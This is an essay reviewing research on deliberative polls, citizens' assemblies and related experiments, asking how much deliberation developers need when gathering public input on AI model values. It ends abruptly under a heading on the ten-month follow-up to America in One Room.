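# How much deliberation public input on AI values needs

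## What public value input is and how the effect of deliberation is measured

Collective value input is the judgements that AI developers and researchers gather from many members of the public about how an AI system should behave, for use in the system's rules or training. In some exercises, participants spend a few minutes reading a request to a chatbot, ranking several possible replies and explaining their ranking. In others, residents meet over several weekends to hear experts, argue and write recommendations. These longer formats rely on deliberation, which means weighing reasons for and against the options with balanced information, usually with people who disagree. They cost far more per person, so it matters how the extra hours affect people's answers. Political scientists have studied this since the 1990s, mostly on subjects such as crime, foreign policy and health care, and their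 measures also apply to questions about AI.

### Why developers ask, and where the answers go

A chatbot asked to help with a business plan for a tobacco company may write the plan or first raise a list of ethical questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses this example to show that OpenAI wants its models to write the plan and treats the moral preamble as a violation of its rules. Plenty of people would choose differently. OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, because success there can be tested objectively, but that intelligence does not determine which trade-offs a model should make between values.

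Somebody therefore has to choose. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says the company asks outsiders because no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and because a model's defaults have great influence even where users can customise it. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public-input exercises on technology, makes a broader case in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*. It argues that society by default leaves building to technologists, direction to investors and the control of risks to regulators, and that this division of labour works too slowly for AI. Both are arguments for consulting the public, but they don't settle how long a consultation should last. A large, quick survey might be enough for a developer that mainly wants to show it listened, but finding out what people would think once they had the facts takes longer.

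The answers can reach a model through a written constitution, a behaviour specification or training data. Anthropic uses a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a long statement of intended values that plays a crucial role in training the company's Claude models. An earlier version was a short list of principles. Anthropic trained its model with automated feedback that rewarded outputs that followed the list and penalised those that didn't, according to the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. In 2023, about a thousand members of the US public helped write such a list for an experimental model.

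OpenAI's Model Spec is a behaviour specification, a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to act. Staff use it to train and test the models. OpenAI's October 2026 post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values. The spec contains hard rules that no user can override and defaults that users can change. Public input is most likely to change the defaults, because OpenAI is less willing to adopt changes to rules higher in the hierarchy.

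Public input could shape models more directly as training data. Developers already train models on people's comparisons of rival responses, and they could add comparisons made by the public. OpenAI has published its participants' rankings for other researchers, though it says it used them to propose changes to the Spec.

The route by which public input reaches a model affects what a consultation should ask. A constitution needs general principles, while training data consist of verdicts on particular cases. People who have thought little about the subject can easily endorse a principle and then reject its application. Staff who draft a specification may notice that participants misread a question, but no one makes that check when a hasty ranking goes straight into training.

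### Three formats and four ingredients

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample of people before and after they deliberate. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell's *Considered Opinions* reports on the first one, which brought 301 people from a national British sample to Manchester in April 1994 to discuss rising crime. In the standard design, organisers draw the sample at random, pay people to attend, and send them balanced briefing materials in advance. They then assign participants at random to small groups. Lightly moderated discussions alternate with sessions in which the whole sample questions a panel of experts, and everyone fills in an anonymous questionnaire at the start and the end. The small groups look rather like focus groups, but Bradburn (1998) points out that researchers usually run focus groups to understand the attitudes people already have, not to measure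 whether taking part changes them.

A citizens' assembly is a body of residents, chosen by lot, who meet over several days or weekends and write recommendations. A citizens' jury is a smaller version, typically of one or two dozen people. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

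An alignment assembly is a public-input exercise on AI behaviour or risk whose results go to an AI developer or a government. Despite the name, it need not involve a meeting. The Collective Intelligence Project introduced the term for its own pilots, and its *Alignment Assemblies* page lists a varied set from 2023. One, run with OpenAI, used a wikisurvey, in which participants can add items for others to vote on, to rank the AI risks that most worried Americans. Another adapted vTaiwan, an existing consultation process in Taiwan, to questions such as copyright and bias in generative AI.

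The formats differ in how much time, information, discussion and facilitation they give participants. Facilitation means the rules and the moderator, human or software, that determine who speaks, on what and in which order. A ranking survey gives participants a few minutes and little of the other three. A deliberative poll provides all four, usually over a weekend, and a citizens' assembly adds more time.

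The assembly's members also have to agree on a text, which complicates any comparison with deliberative polls. Organisers of those polls ask for no joint decision and discourage even a show of hands, because they want each person's private answer. If opinions converge in an assembly, it may simply be because the organisers asked for agreement.

### Deliberation as a matter of degree

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues set four conditions for deliberation: participants exchange relevant arguments and information, the material comes from more than one side, people respond to one another, and they reconsider their own views with an open mind. Conversations can meet each condition to different degrees, so Luskin and colleagues treat deliberation as the high end of a continuum. The top is an unattainable ideal that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the ideal speech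 situation, in which every argument is answered and people feel no pressure except from reasons. At the bottom, nobody says anything of substance. Most everyday political talk falls near the bottom because people tend to talk to others like themselves, know little about the subject and avoid disagreement.

On this view, it is useful to ask how far an exercise moved people up the scale, but it makes little sense to ask whether it "was" deliberation. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) therefore present deliberative polls as experiments in increasing deliberation.

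Deliberation aims at a considered judgement, the view a person holds after learning the relevant facts and weighing the competing arguments. Luskin and colleagues work with an idealised form, the "full-consideration attitude", which is what someone would think with unlimited information and reflection. They define it as the attitude most in line with the person's own values and interests, so two people can reach different ones without either having made a mistake. They concede that nobody ever observes this attitude, so everything researchers measure is a stand-in for it.

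### What researchers measure

The simplest proxy is knowledge gain, which researchers measure by asking participants factual questions before and after the event and counting the additional correct answers. Luskin and Fishkin's *Deliberation and Learning* finds that many participants across a series of deliberative polls learn a lot, and that learning and shifts in average opinion frequently occur together. These quizzes can show that participants learned facts, but not that they used them.

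A second approach is to grade the discussion itself. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) presents the Discourse Quality Index, which is based on Habermas's account of fair argument. Coders split a debate into speeches, keep those that contain a demand (a proposal about what someone should or should not do), and score each on seven scales.

| Category | Scale | Lowest score | Highest score |
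|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0–1 | An interruption disturbs the speaker | The speaker takes part normally |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | A demand without a reason | At least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | An appeal to a group's interests | An appeal to the common good |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | Only negative remarks about the people a policy would help | At least one explicitly positive remark |
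| Respect for others' demands | 0–2 | Only negative remarks | At least one explicitly positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | The speaker ignores them | The speaker acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | The speaker sticks to a position | The speaker offers a compromise that fits the agenda |

Two of the index's creators tested it on a 1998 British parliamentary debate about women's issues. One member demanded continued support for a fair-play programme without explaining why, and scored 0 for justification. Another argued for taxing men and women separately because it would give abused women the courage to leave home. This scored 2 because it linked the demand to a result. The coders agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5 per cent. That figure somewhat overstates the index's reliability, because nobody complained of an interruption and so all 56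 speeches got the same score for participation. Agreement was 73 per cent on the level of justification, which requires more judgement from the coder.

Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Conclusion and research outlook* that agreement between coders does not show that they are measuring deliberation. Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of their index because coders cannot see whether a speaker means what he says. Bächtiger and Lindell add that research has produced no thresholds for high and low quality, so a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with another. The index also records nothing when a quiet participant listens for two days and changes her mind. A nurse who talks only about what nurses need from a medical chatbot scores 0 for content, however useful the remark is to the developer.

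The remaining measures concern opinions themselves. Net change is the shift in a group's average. Gross change is the average size of individual shifts, whatever their direction. Take 100 people who answer on a five-point scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so that one step is 0.25. After a discussion 30 of them move up one step, 30 move down one step and 40 stay where they were:

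- net change = (30 × 0.25 − 30 × 0.25) / 100 = 0
- gross change = (30 × 0.25 + 30 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.15

The two averages are the same, although 60 people changed their answers. If 45 had moved up and 15 down, gross change would still be 0.15, but net change would be 0.075.

Net and gross change don't measure the spread of opinion. Suppose the 30 who moved up began at "disagree", the 30 who moved down began at "agree", and all of them joined the other 40 at the neutral midpoint. Everyone now holds the same view. If the movements were reversed, a unanimous group would split three ways, with the same net and gross change.

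Han, Fishkin and Luskin, in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, reviewed 22 deliberative polls from around the world and found that statistically significant net change is much more common than not, though it varies with the issue and the setting. They consider net change more important for democracy than gross change, because if as many people move one way as the other, poll and election results stay the same and so does policy. This argument applies well to a developer that sets one default for all users. It is weaker for a developer that offers different defaults to different groups, because then it matters who holds which view, and gross change can alter that even when the average stays the same.

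The measured changes are moderate. In 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants, Luskin and colleagues calculated an average net change of 0.092, ignoring direction, and an average gross change of 0.203 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a five-point question, the average answer would shift by a little over a third of a step, and a typical individual's answer by about four-fifths of a step. The average shifts less because more than half of the individual movement cancels out.

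Some of that movement would have happened without deliberation. People often answer the same question differently the second time for no particular reason, and news can break between the two questionnaires. Researchers can account for this with a control group of similar people who answer both questionnaires but do not deliberate. If support for a rule rises by 15 points among participants and by 8 among controls, the event accounts for 7 points. This correction is especially important for gross change, because random changes in opposite directions add up instead of canceling out. If 20 of 100 controls in the example above had moved up a step and 20 had moved down a step, they would show a gross change of 0.10 without having discussed anything. The comparison is most reliable when researchers assign people to the two groups at random, because people who volunteer to deliberate differ from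 those who decline.

### Three meanings of a stable opinion

Organisers often want a result that is stable, and they can mean quite different things by it.

One meaning is that the opinion lasts, which researchers test by asking participants again weeks or months later and comparing them with controls. How long opinions need to last to be useful to a developer is debatable, since OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec no more than about three months ahead of what its models already do. Lasting opinions also aren't necessarily good ones, since people can hold a prejudice all their lives.

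Stability can also mean that a second sample would reach the same result. For a plain survey, the likely difference between samples can mostly be calculated from their size. If half of 1,000 randomly chosen people favour a rule, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. With 40 people, a plausible size for a citizens' assembly, it is about 15. Discussion adds to the uncertainty because people who talk to each other no longer give independent answers, and one persuasive member can sway the whole group. The only real test is to repeat the discussion with a second group.

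Finally, an opinion may be stable in that more deliberation would not change it. This sense is the closest to considered judgement and the hardest to test. Organisers can extend the process and see whether opinions keep changing, but people may also stop changing their minds because they are tired. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) face this difficulty in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, where they propose aligning powerful AI with "the will of humanity". They build on Thomas Hobbes, who defines the will as "the last appetite, or aversion, immediately adhering to the action". But that is only the appetite a person had when time ran out, and another hour might have produced a different one.

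An opinion can be stable in one of these senses but not in another. If researchers repeat a five-minute survey of several thousand people a week later with new respondents, they should get nearly the same percentages. But those percentages might still shift if the respondents first spent an afternoon with a good briefing document.

### Why a change of opinion does not show improvement

Luskin and colleagues call an attitude more "appropriate" the closer it is to the one the person would hold after full consideration. They define this as 1 − |A − A*|, where A is the person's current attitude and A* is their full-consideration attitude. Suppose someone's attitude on whether chatbots should discuss drug doses is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and her A* is 0.75. If discussion moves her to 1, her attitude has shifted by half the scale, but its appropriateness is still 0.75. In practice nobody knows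 A*, so researchers can observe only how far an attitude moved.

People may change their views during deliberation because they weighed the merits, or because of social pressures. They like approval and avoid open disagreement, and some speak more confidently than others. Luskin and colleagues reason that such pressures should make a group's members grow more alike and move the group's average opinion towards the nearer extreme and towards the opinions of its men and its richer or better-educated members. They looked for these patterns in 2,601 cases, each pairing one small group with one issue. Groups grew more alike in 59.5 per cent of cases, but only very slightly on average. They moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4 per cent, and towards the socially advantaged in 45 to 48 per cent, depending on the kind of advantage.

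This is good evidence that group discussion doesn't routinely distort opinion, at least under the strict design of a deliberative poll. It is weaker evidence that opinions improved. If the briefing materials favoured one side on every issue, they could shift opinions towards that side in every group. The averages might still come out near zero, because the shift would be towards the nearer extreme on some issues and away from it on others. James Fishkin, a co-author, devised deliberative polling, which is a reason to look for tests by people with less of a stake in the method.

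If the people who learned most also changed their opinions most, information is a more likely cause than pressure. Luskin and colleagues compared these two explanations in the Manchester poll. But the people who learned most may differ from the rest in other ways, and people can learn true facts from a rigged selection. A skilled manipulator, who deceives people or bypasses their reasoning, also changes opinions, possibly a great deal.

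Deliberation can be worthwhile even when it doesn't change a participant's answer. Someone may arrive with a hunch that a chatbot should refuse a certain request, hear the best arguments on the other side, and leave with the same answer but much better reasons for it. Both net and gross change would be zero in this case.

Even solid evidence of improvement would not show which part of the process caused it. Participants in a deliberative poll receive the briefing, discussion, experts and moderator together, so comparing them with a control group that stays at home measures only the combined effect.

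## New Haven, Queensland and Tanzania: separating information from discussion

To find out which part of a deliberative poll changes people's opinions, researchers need participants who received some parts without the others. If reading the briefing causes most of the change, an AI developer could email it to thousands of people and collect considered judgements for little more than an ordinary survey costs.

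Most deliberative polls can't separate the effects of information from those of discussion, because all the participants get both. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues call this "one, grand, undifferentiated treatment" in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. Their poll in New Haven, Connecticut, was the first designed to separate the parts of that treatment.

### New Haven: a questionnaire halfway through

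The researchers interviewed 1,032 people in and around New Haven by telephone, and 133 of them came for a weekend in March 2002. The two local issues were the regional airport, which could expand its passenger service, keep it as it was or end it, and the property tax that towns collect from new businesses. Each town could keep all of the tax, the towns could agree to share some, the state could offer incentives for sharing, or the state could require sharing.

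The researchers randomly assigned participants to sixteen small groups, then randomly chose which issue each group would take first. On Saturday morning, eight groups discussed the airport and eight discussed revenue sharing, and each half questioned a panel of experts on its issue. Everyone then filled in the questionnaire. In the afternoon the two halves swapped issues, and on Sunday morning all the groups went over both issues before answering the questions a final time.

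The comparison depends on Saturday's questionnaire. By then both halves had received the same briefing on both issues and had the same time to talk about them at home. They differed only in what they had discussed that morning, so if the people who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their minds about it and the others had not, the morning session must have been responsible.

Participants rated each option from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The researchers then subtracted one rating from another, which gives scales from −1 to 1. These are the average changes between the telephone interview and Saturday's questionnaire:

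| Scale | Had discussed the issue | Had not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or encouraged sharing, minus local control | +0.313 | −0.012 | +0.325 |
| Voluntary or encouraged sharing, minus compulsory sharing | +0.085 | +0.039 | +0.046 |
| Expanding the airport's service, minus ending it | −0.168 | −0.085 | −0.083 |

Only the 0.325 is statistically significant, and it is large, at about a sixth of the scale. People who had been briefed on revenue sharing but had not yet discussed it stayed where they were. They then moved by 0.318 over the rest of the weekend, when they did discuss it, and the two halves finished almost level. On the choice between voluntary and compulsory sharing, the morning made no clear difference, but the half that discussed the issue in the afternoon then moved more than twice as far as the other.

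Average support for airport expansion, by contrast, fell by 0.125 before Saturday's questionnaire and hardly moved afterwards. People who had discussed the airport did not differ reliably from those who hadn't. Farrar and colleagues infer that most of this shift happened before the weekend, when people were reading the briefing and talking to family and coworkers.

The sessions also changed how people's rankings fitted together, which matters to anyone who asks the public to rank a chatbot's possible replies. Suppose that three equal groups rank full help, help with a warning, and refusal. The first prefers full help, then the warning, then refusal; the second prefers the warning, then refusal, then full help; and the third prefers refusal, then full help, then the warning. Two-thirds of people prefer full help to a warning, two-thirds prefer a warning to refusal, and two-thirds prefer refusal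 to full help, so the winner depends on which pair the organiser puts to a vote. This happens because the third group ranks the middle option last. If that group moved the warning up to second place, everybody would have a favourite point on a line from permissive to strict and would like other options less the further they lay from it. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked, and when everybody has them, some option beats or ties with every other.

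Farrar and colleagues calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one such line. On revenue sharing, that share rose from 47 to 78 per cent among those who discussed the issue on Saturday morning, and from 56 to 63 per cent among the rest. The airport session again made little difference. People can place the options along the same line and still want different points on it, so the share doesn't measure agreement.

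The experiment is good evidence that attending a session can change opinions when a briefing in the post does not, but it doesn't show whether participants needed to talk to each other. The Saturday morning session on revenue sharing included experts as well as small groups, and the researchers could not separate their effects. The session also informed people far more effectively than the briefing. Those who attended raised their score on factual questions about revenue sharing from 23.5 to 64 per cent, while the others went from 27.3 to only 33.6.

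### Whether familiarity explains the airport

Farrar and colleagues think opinions on the airport changed less than opinions on revenue sharing because people already knew the airport issue. In the year before the poll, the region's main newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. At the first interview, participants correctly answered 38.6 per cent of the questions on the airport and 25.4 per cent of those on revenue sharing.

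The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The two issues differ in many ways besides familiarity, which was not among the hypotheses the researchers set out to test. Each of those knowledge scores is based on two questions. Farrar and colleagues also note that 77 per cent of people's airport rankings fitted a single line at the start, compared with 52 per cent for revenue sharing, which might suggest that public argument had already ordered the airport options along that line. But they acknowledge that a fit is easier with fewer options, and the airport had three while revenue sharing had four. If people ranked at random, about 67 per cent of rankings of three options would fit a given line, compared with 33 per cent of rankings of four. Relative to those chance levels, both issues began roughly 30 per cent of the way to a perfect fit.

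Other polls provide some evidence. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), the published version, cites a correlation of −0.61 across seven deliberative polls between how much participants knew beforehand and how far average opinion moved. The correlation is in the expected direction, but with only seven polls, two unrelated quantities would show one at least this strong about one time in seven.

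If familiarity does reduce opinion change, it could do so for two reasons. People may have already heard the arguments and settled on a view that would survive more of them, or years of one-sided talk may have entrenched them in a view that a weekend cannot shift. Farrar and colleagues allow for both. A developer who finds that opinions on a well-known AI controversy don't change therefore can't conclude that they were considered judgements to begin with. The New Haven result suggests that opinions would shift more on less familiar questions, such as how a chatbot should weigh a user's privacy against someone else's safety, but it is a single result about property tax.

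### Queensland: change before the discussion

In *Reflective Democracy* (2003), the political theorist Robert Goodin proposes "democratic deliberation within", in which people weigh an issue privately by imagining themselves in the position of others. On this view, conversation is useful because it may prompt such thinking. If Goodin is right, anything else that prompts it should work nearly as well, and millions of people can do it at once, which is not possible in a conversation.

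In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a twelve-person citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Queensland, Australia. They questioned the jurors after an information phase and again after a phase of formal discussion. They report that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the discussion.

This jury provides limited evidence because it had only twelve members, each making up 8 per cent of the total, and there was no control group. The order of the phases also favours the information phase, because jurors' opinions are least settled at the start and those who have already shifted have less room to shift further. Ruling this out would require other juries that began with discussion, but those jurors would probably have little to discuss without the information.

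A deeper problem is that the jurors knew a discussion was coming. Someone who expects to defend an opinion in front of eleven others has a good reason to listen to the evidence and think about it. If so, expecting the discussion contributed to the effect of the information phase, and an organiser who cancelled the discussion to save money might find that the information phase stopped working. Niemeyer and fellow researchers later sided, in *How Deliberation Happens* (2024), with the view that people reason poorly alone and much better in groups.

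### Tanzania: a film with and without two days of talk

A much larger experiment compared information with deliberation directly. Tanzania had discovered natural gas off its coast, worth roughly fifteen times the country's annual output, and had to decide what to do with the money. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) interviewed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban blocks. In a randomly chosen half of these places, 702 people watched a half-hour film about the arguments for and against various policies. The researchers then invited 401 randomly chosen viewers to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam, and 370 went. The participants alternated between discussing the policies in small groups and questioning experts. Interviewers telephoned everyone some weeks later.

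The film alone had no detectable effect on any of the five policy measures. The film and the event together raised support for selling the gas abroad, and for spending the proceeds on social services, by about 0.3 standard deviations each, enough to move a person from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 62nd percentile. Support for transparency and oversight rose by 0.14 standard deviations, and support for paying the money to households in cash fell by about 0.3. Support for saving the money stayed low.

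Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself, not information, produced these changes. Random assignment makes this the strongest of the comparisons and deals with the worry that people who agree to deliberate are unusual. But while both groups had the same thirty minutes of film, the deliberation group also had two days in which nationally known experts answered their questions, so they received more information as well as more conversation. Film viewers gained 0.13 standard deviations on a knowledge test, and people invited to the event gained more than 0.3. Sandefur and colleagues describe the two gains as statistically indistinguishable, which may well be true but offers little reassurance when one estimate is more than twice the other. The experiment does establish that a short film cannot replace a two-day event.

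The Tanzania study also gives evidence about who influenced participants. The researchers assigned facilitators to groups at random, and participants did not move towards their facilitator's opinions or towards the view that most of their group had held at the start. The experts' influence is harder to rule out, because all the groups took part in the same programme and comparing them cannot reveal an effect the experts had on everyone. Participants did end up closer to Tanzania's policy elite on cash payments. But two days of discussion did not move them towards the orthodox advice that a country with new gas money should save much of it, which counts against simple deference.

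### Ireland: the same papers at home

O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter (2012), in *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*, made a similar comparison at We the Citizens, an Irish pilot assembly. They later published the work as *Does talking matter?*. In 2011 a hundred people spent a weekend at tables of eight, with a trained facilitator at each table. On the Sunday morning they discussed how the government should close its budget deficit. Another 101 people received the same papers on the deficit but stayed at home, and a further group answered the questions twice without receiving anything. The figures below are percentages before and after.

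| Position | Assembly | Papers only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a property tax | 58 → 40 | 53, no significant change | 59, no significant change |
| For water charges | 62 → 85 | No change | 49 → 54 |
| Against selling state assets | 49 → 91 | 53 → 49 | 50 → 46 |
| For cutting spending over raising taxes | 66 → 74 | 61 → 66 | 63 → 68 |

Support for spending cuts rose by 8 points in the assembly, but it also rose by 5 points among people who had done nothing. The other three shifts are too big to be explained by a similar background change.

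The Irish results also cast doubt on the idea that people don't change their minds about familiar issues. Ireland was in a severe financial crisis, and the budget was probably among the most discussed subjects in the country, yet opposition to selling state assets rose by 42 points.

O'Malley and colleagues call their study a quasi-experiment, because they did not assign people at random. The people who received only the papers had said they were interested in the weekend but couldn't come, and they were somewhat less interested in politics from the start. Nobody checked whether they had read the papers, so some of them may not have.

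Gross change was larger in the assembly than among the people who read the papers at home on seven of the eight questions, but significantly larger on only two, the sale of state assets and student fees. On both, the two advocates who addressed the assembly agreed with each other. The people at home had the same experts' papers, but reading that two people agree is probably less persuasive than watching them do so among people who seem persuaded. The larger change in the assembly on these two questions might be a reasonable response to expert consensus or it might be deference, but neither is much like weighing competing arguments.

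### Two US senators: thinking alone against typing to others

In Tanzania and Ireland the people who received only information were under no pressure to think about it. Goodin's argument is about people who do think, so neither study tests it fairly. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a fair test. In 2017 two US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, agreed to receive a report on what some of their constituents thought about immigration reform. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions and analysed the answers of 402 people.

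In the public condition, 198 people joined small online groups. They watched short videos, considered the advantages and drawbacks of three approaches to immigration, and discussed them by text chat with a moderator for 45 minutes to an hour. In the individual condition, 102 people worked through the same videos and trade-offs in a questionnaire that required a minimum time on each screen. The remaining 102 had access to the same material but could skip it.

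Everyone then answered 41 questions, which the researchers sorted into nine categories and scored from 0 to 100. Compared with people who could skip the material, those who had to work through it alone scored 3.3 points higher on average, and those who discussed it scored 5.8 points higher. Most of the gap between working alone and discussion came from how people felt about the exercise. Discussion raised people's opinion of the session by 10 points, compared with 4 for working alone. It raised enthusiasm about the issue by 9 points, compared with 3, and the sense of having changed one's mind by 9, compared with 5. Working alone raised factual knowledge by 7 points and discussion raised it by 4, although that difference could easily be chance.

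This is decent support for Goodin's claim about learning. A questionnaire that keeps people from rushing taught them at least as much as a discussion with strangers, and it is far easier to offer to many people. The study is much less informative about opinions, because the researchers asked people whether their minds had changed instead of comparing their policy positions before and after. People are not very good at noticing such changes, and someone who enjoyed a conversation may well credit it with a change that never happened.

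The two conditions also differed in length and convenience. Participants in the individual condition could finish in 10 to 20 minutes whenever they liked, while the discussion groups met at a fixed time. The groups lost people with less flexible schedules, so the researchers had to reweight the sample to make the conditions comparable. Minozzi and colleagues think public deliberation may be worthwhile, but they concede that the effects are small enough that it may not be. They also suggest that its main value may be in giving people a reason to think about hard questions at all, a possibility the Queensland jury also raised.

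### Five explanations that did not fit

If reading, learning or good discussion changes opinions, people who do more of it should change their opinions more. Sanders (2012) tested this in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, using data from Europolis, a three-day deliberative poll held near Brussels in 2009. In the poll, 348 people from across the European Union discussed immigration and climate change. Compared with a control group of 729, participants became more favourable to immigrants and more willing to put the climate ahead of economic growth. They also came to think better of the EU, which was not on the agenda.

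Sanders tested five explanations. The first was that people who volunteer for such events are simply different, but the effect survived when he weighted the participants to match the controls on gender, education and interest in politics. For the other four he looked for differences among the participants themselves:

- If knowledge mattered, those who learned most should have moved most.
- If the quality of discussion mattered, groups that rated their discussions highly should have moved more than groups that didn't.
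- If people were conforming, those furthest from their group's average should have moved towards it.
- If arguments persuaded them, those who found the experts, politicians, documents or other participants most useful should have changed most.

The results did not support any of this. Sanders counts 72 separate estimates, of which four were statistically significant, and one of those was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Chance alone would have produced three or four significant results.

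The null result on knowledge is surprising, because Luskin and colleagues had found in earlier polls that the participants who ended up knowing most also tended to change their views most. Sanders also measured knowledge their way and got almost the same result. However, his measures are rough. Knowledge is a score out of six, and the quality of a group's discussion is the average rating its own members gave it. Most people rate an event generously when it has just put them up in a nice hotel. Measures this rough could easily fail to detect a real mechanism, so the result is better evidence that nobody has yet identified what causes opinion change than that knowledge and discussion don't matter.

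Comparing participants with one another also cannot detect a cause that affects all of them equally. Sanders suggests that the organisers may be such a cause. Liberal-minded academics tend to organise deliberative polls, and their outlook may influence the atmosphere of the event however hard they try to be neutral. This would fit the participants' warmer feelings about the EU, although three days of friendly contact with other Europeans could have had the same result. Sanders proposes testing the idea by running otherwise identical events with a different ethos.

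Two pieces of evidence suggest that atmosphere does not explain all of the change in opinion. Participants also answered the questions when they arrived in Brussels and again at the end. On all four measures of opinion about immigration and climate change, more than half of the shift up to the end of the event had already happened by arrival. Time with the organisers cannot have caused that part, though their briefing materials might have. In New Haven, both halves of the sample spent Saturday morning with the same organisers in the same setting, and only the half that discussed revenue sharing changed its mind about it. A general ethos would have affected both halves. However, the New Haven design does not guard against a slant in the revenue-sharing session itself, which would have affected only the half that attended.

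### Reading, thinking alone and talking

The studies differ on how much opinions change before discussion begins. In Queensland and at Europolis, much of the change came early. O'Malley and colleagues cite a Danish deliberative poll on joining the euro in which opinions changed more in the three weeks after recruitment, when participants received the briefing, than during the deliberation weekend. But in Tanzania, people who only saw the film did not change their opinions, and in Ireland, people who only received the papers mostly did not either.

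Anticipating a meeting could explain why these results differ, except in New Haven. Participants in Queensland, Denmark and Brussels were preparing for a meeting, while the Irish readers and the Tanzanian viewers were not. In New Haven, the people who discussed the airport first had the briefing and knew they would also discuss revenue sharing, but by Saturday's questionnaire they had learned little about revenue sharing and had not changed their minds about it. Perhaps people prepare only for the topics on which they already have something to say. This guess would also explain the airport results.

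The briefing may not have caused all of the early change. Neither the Queensland jury nor the Danish poll had a control group, and Europolis did not survey its control group in May, so news, a European election campaign or a switch from telephone to on-site questions could all have contributed. New Haven and Tanzania deserve more weight because they are the two studies that assigned people at random and measured their opinions directly. Both found that information without a discussion session did little, except perhaps on an issue that people had been arguing about for years. A developer who emails people a briefing and then surveys them should not expect considered judgements.

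Judging by the senators' experiment, making people work through the material is an easy way to help them learn the facts. None of these studies tested whether it also changes what they want.

Every group that talked and changed its opinions also had more time and better access to experts than the group it was compared with. An experiment could isolate the effect of talking by giving two random halves of a sample the same weekend, briefing and experts, and having only one half meet in small groups. None of these teams ran that experiment, so it is still unknown how much of the change comes from conversation between ordinary participants.

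## America in One Room: how far a weekend moved opinion and how long it lasted

The New Haven researchers asked their last questions before anyone went home, so they could not tell whether the changes lasted. Some of the best evidence on that comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 523 registered voters from around the United States to a hotel in Dallas in September 2019. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. Both groups answered questions again ten months later, during a presidential campaign.

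### The weekend in Dallas

Participants arrived on a Thursday afternoon and left after lunch on Sunday. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual alternation of small-group discussions and expert panels, in 90-minute sessions. Immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy each had both kinds of session. With one of each, a subject received three hours, half of them in small groups.

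That is less time than "a long weekend" suggests. The groups averaged about 13 people, so an equal share of the time would have given each person about seven minutes to speak on immigration. The agenda had 47 policy proposals, so groups had an average of just under ten minutes to discuss each. An AI developer that asked dozens of questions in the same amount of time would also get only minutes of discussion on each.

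Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised between Republicans and Democrats. On each of these, at least 15 per cent of one party's supporters started at 0 and at least 15 per cent of the other's started at 10, and most of each party's supporters who took a side were on the same side as their party's extreme.

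On 20 of the 26, the two parties' average ratings moved significantly closer together than they did in the control group. The table gives average ratings before and after for three of the larger shifts and one exception.

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
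| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal of investment in renewable energy | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

Opinions changed a lot in three hours of deliberation. Republican support for sending undocumented immigrants home fell from 79 to 40 per cent, while Republican support for the trade agreement rose from 23 to 62 per cent. Democratic support for the newborns' bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent.

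On each of these proposals, both parties moved in the same direction rather than meeting in the middle. Support for the bond fell in both, and the gap narrowed because it fell more among Democrats, who had started out more supportive. Support for the trade agreement rose in both. The shared direction is more useful to someone seeking policy advice than the narrower gap, because it suggests that people with different loyalties found the same arguments convincing.

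Fishkin and colleagues also found that participants who had started at 0 and those who had started at 10 ended up closer together on all 26 proposals. This alone would mean little, because a person at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so even random answers would produce some convergence. But controls who started at the extremes had the same room to move, and participants converged significantly more than they did on every proposal.

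*America in One Room*, a summary by Helena, which convened the event, reports that participants' score on seven factual questions also rose from 46 to 60 per cent, while the control group's rose by one point. Supporters of each party afterwards rated the other party 13 to 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale.

### Ten months later

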